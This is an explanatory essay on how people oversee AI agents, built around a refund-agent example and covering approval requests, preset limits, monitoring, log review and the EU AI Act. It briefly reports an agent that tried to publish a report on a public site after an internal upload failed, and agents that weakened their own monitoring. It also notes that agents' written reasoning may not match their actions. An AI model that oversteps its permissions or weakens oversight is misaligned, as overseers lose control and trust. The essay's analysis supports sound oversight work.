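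Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have wrongly blocked in this test. Still, low stakes can't easily explain why testers did worse after many requests, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

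Evidence from real use also favors the automated check, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many people also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Even if a company tells its staff to approve every action, almost all actions may be running without their approval after a month.

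An agent can instead ask for approval once, for the whole plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which the agent presents a plan that the user can edit before the agent acts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans only because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. But a plan would at least show the new bank details and the payment together.

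A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing someone's travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit that the agent didn't know about. The agent then has to either guess or stop and ask.

### Approving only what can't be undone

IMDA considers it impractical at scale for humans to continuously oversee everything agents do. It instead recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's job, and for actions that cross a boundary set by the user, such as purchases above a certain amount.

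Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. In the refund example, three of the eight actions are partly or wholly irreversible.

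The shop would therefore have to choose which of them need approval. If it required approval only for refunds over €100, and these made up 50 of the 1,000, an employee could review them all in two and a half hours by spending three minutes on each. Three minutes is enough time to look at the photo and notice new bank details.

Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

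- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- For 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

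The scheme is sensible, but Dayos is too confident that mistakes in the first group leave no lasting damage, because reversing an action in the software doesn't always reverse its consequences. If the agent resets a password for the wrong person, an engineer can reset it again, but that person may have already spent two weeks copying files.

The shop's customers face a bigger gap. Suppose the agent wrongly decides that the customer broke the kettle and refuses the refund. No money moves, so a rule about approving payments doesn't apply. The shop could easily reverse the refusal, but it won't if the customer gives up. Rules that depend on payments therefore protect the shop much better than they protect the customer. The shop could close part of this gap by having someone also read refusals, or at least a sample.

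The approvals that remain also have to be effective. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason for high-risk approvals. It advises organisations to track how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, because very few rejections or very fast answers may indicate that nobody is reading the requests. An excellent agent would also produce few rejections, so these numbers are a reason to investigate, not proof of poor oversight. If no approver can be reached, IMDA advises that the action should not go ahead.

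Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data supports this argument but doesn't justify giving up human approval of a few serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Limits set in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the head of human resources issues an authorisation before each monthly run. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the most it may pay out in total (base salaries plus a margin). Hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks any that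 fall outside them.

The main reasons for such limits are speed and consistency. An agent that makes 20 wrong payments a minute will have made 200 if a manager takes ten minutes to notice and stop it, but a spending limit applies to the first payment that exceeds it. The limit also applies in the same way at any time of the week.

IMDA prefers limits in the software to instructions in the agent's prompt. If the refund agent has no tool for changing bank details, no message can make it change them. The shop then needs another way to serve customers who really have moved banks, and could have a person handle those cases.

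It matters whether a limit applies to each refund or to the daily total. A limit of €100 per refund would not stop the agent from wrongly refunding 1,000 kettles at €60 each, which would cost €60,000. With a daily limit of €20,000, the agent would have to stop after 333 refunds, but that limit would also delay legitimate refunds on the busiest day after Christmas.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation, and IMDA agrees that organisations can't anticipate all risks. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt, but few people would have thought to include it in a list of forbidden actions.

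A list of *permitted* actions deals with that kind of surprise. If the agent may save reports only to two named drives, it may not save them to the public site, even though nobody thought of that site. IMDA recommends a similar approach, denying new types of action by default until someone has set a policy for them. Unforeseen actions then go to a person for a decision, which adds some delay.

A limit on payments can't reveal an unexpected problem when the agent's actions are all permitted. Suppose the kettles are catching fire rather than breaking in delivery. The agent promptly refunds each customer, stays under every limit and closes the case. After a month it has handled 40 reports of scorched kitchens, and nobody at the shop knows that the kettle is dangerous.

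Limits also depend on who writes them. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules letting some commands run without a request for approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. People who write a rule to stop the requests have different reasons from a payroll manager who works out a ceiling. IMDA's rule of thumb, that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, prevents only the worst of these overly broad rules.

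On balance, the objection is a reason to revise limits often and add other safeguards, but a weak reason to do without limits. A limit that is too strict usually causes a delay that someone can fix, while a missing limit can cost the shop €60,000 in a day.

### Watching live and reading the logs

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to shift from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. In Anthropic's February data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people step in when it matters.

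That may be too generous. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. These are mostly people steering their own work, which is little evidence of whether they would notice harm to somebody else.

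People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models had some form of human involvement, but on complex tasks only 67% did. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Watching an agent also has practical limits. Half of turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, and a refund agent could have paid the refund and sent the email by then. By early January, the longest one in 1,000 turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. Organisations therefore need alerts that call a person, for example when an agent keeps trying to open a file it has no right to see. Alerts work only while the monitoring stays on, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions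 as permission to weaken the monitoring.

A stop button is also more complicated for an agent than for a model that gives one answer. If a manager stops the refund agent just after action 6, the customer has the money but the case is still open. When the agent restarts, it may pay the refund again. The shop needs a stop function that finishes or cancels the current case, and a record of what the agent has already done.

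Agents can also stop themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful when the agent is unsure, but the thief's message about the kettle would give it little reason to be unsure.

Reading logs afterwards is the slowest safeguard and can't bring back the €60, but it is the most likely way to discover the burning kettles. Someone who read 50 closed cases a week, or just counted the products in them, would soon notice that one kettle kept appearing. They could also search for payments made within an hour of a change of bank details.

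Reviewers should look mainly at what the agent did, because IMDA warns that the reasoning an agent writes down may not faithfully explain its actions. Reviewers also need the evidence to still exist, but in the refund example the agent deletes the photo as soon as it closes the case. The shop should delay that deletion until after the review.

### What EU law asks of the refund agent

The EU has no special rules for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, the European Commission explains that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

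Scholars disagree about how well the Act works for agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that legislators passed the Act before agents were in wide use, and think it faces significant obstacles in governing them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that planning in many steps and using tools amplify risks that existing law already addresses in principle, although applying that law to agents still takes dedicated analysis.

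The refund agent example supports the more pessimistic view, at least on oversight. Refunds for kettles are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop probably has no duty under Article 14 or 26 to have anyone oversee the agent. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents that deal with people, so the customer should at least learn that they are writing to a machine. Article 22 of the GDPR might also help if the agent refuses a refund the customer is legally entitled to, because that refusal could count as a decision with legal effects.

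Whether an agent counts as high-risk could depend on how its provider advertises it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A shop that handles kettle refunds with a "do any office task" agent might therefore be using a high-risk system, while a competitor with a specialised refund agent would not, even though both agents take the same eight actions.

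Even where Article 14 applies, its requirements for an agent are unclear. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's "output", but that could mean each of the eight actions or only the finished refund. If it means each action, the provider has to build in a way for overseers to intervene between the change of bank details and the payment. If it means only the finished refund, an employee who can ask for the money back might be enough.

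In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, dated 16 November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommend stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Singapore also uses reversibility as one of its main tests for when a person should approve an action. Article 14 doesn't mention reversibility as a reason for more oversight, but a provider could consider it when matching oversight measures to the system's risks.
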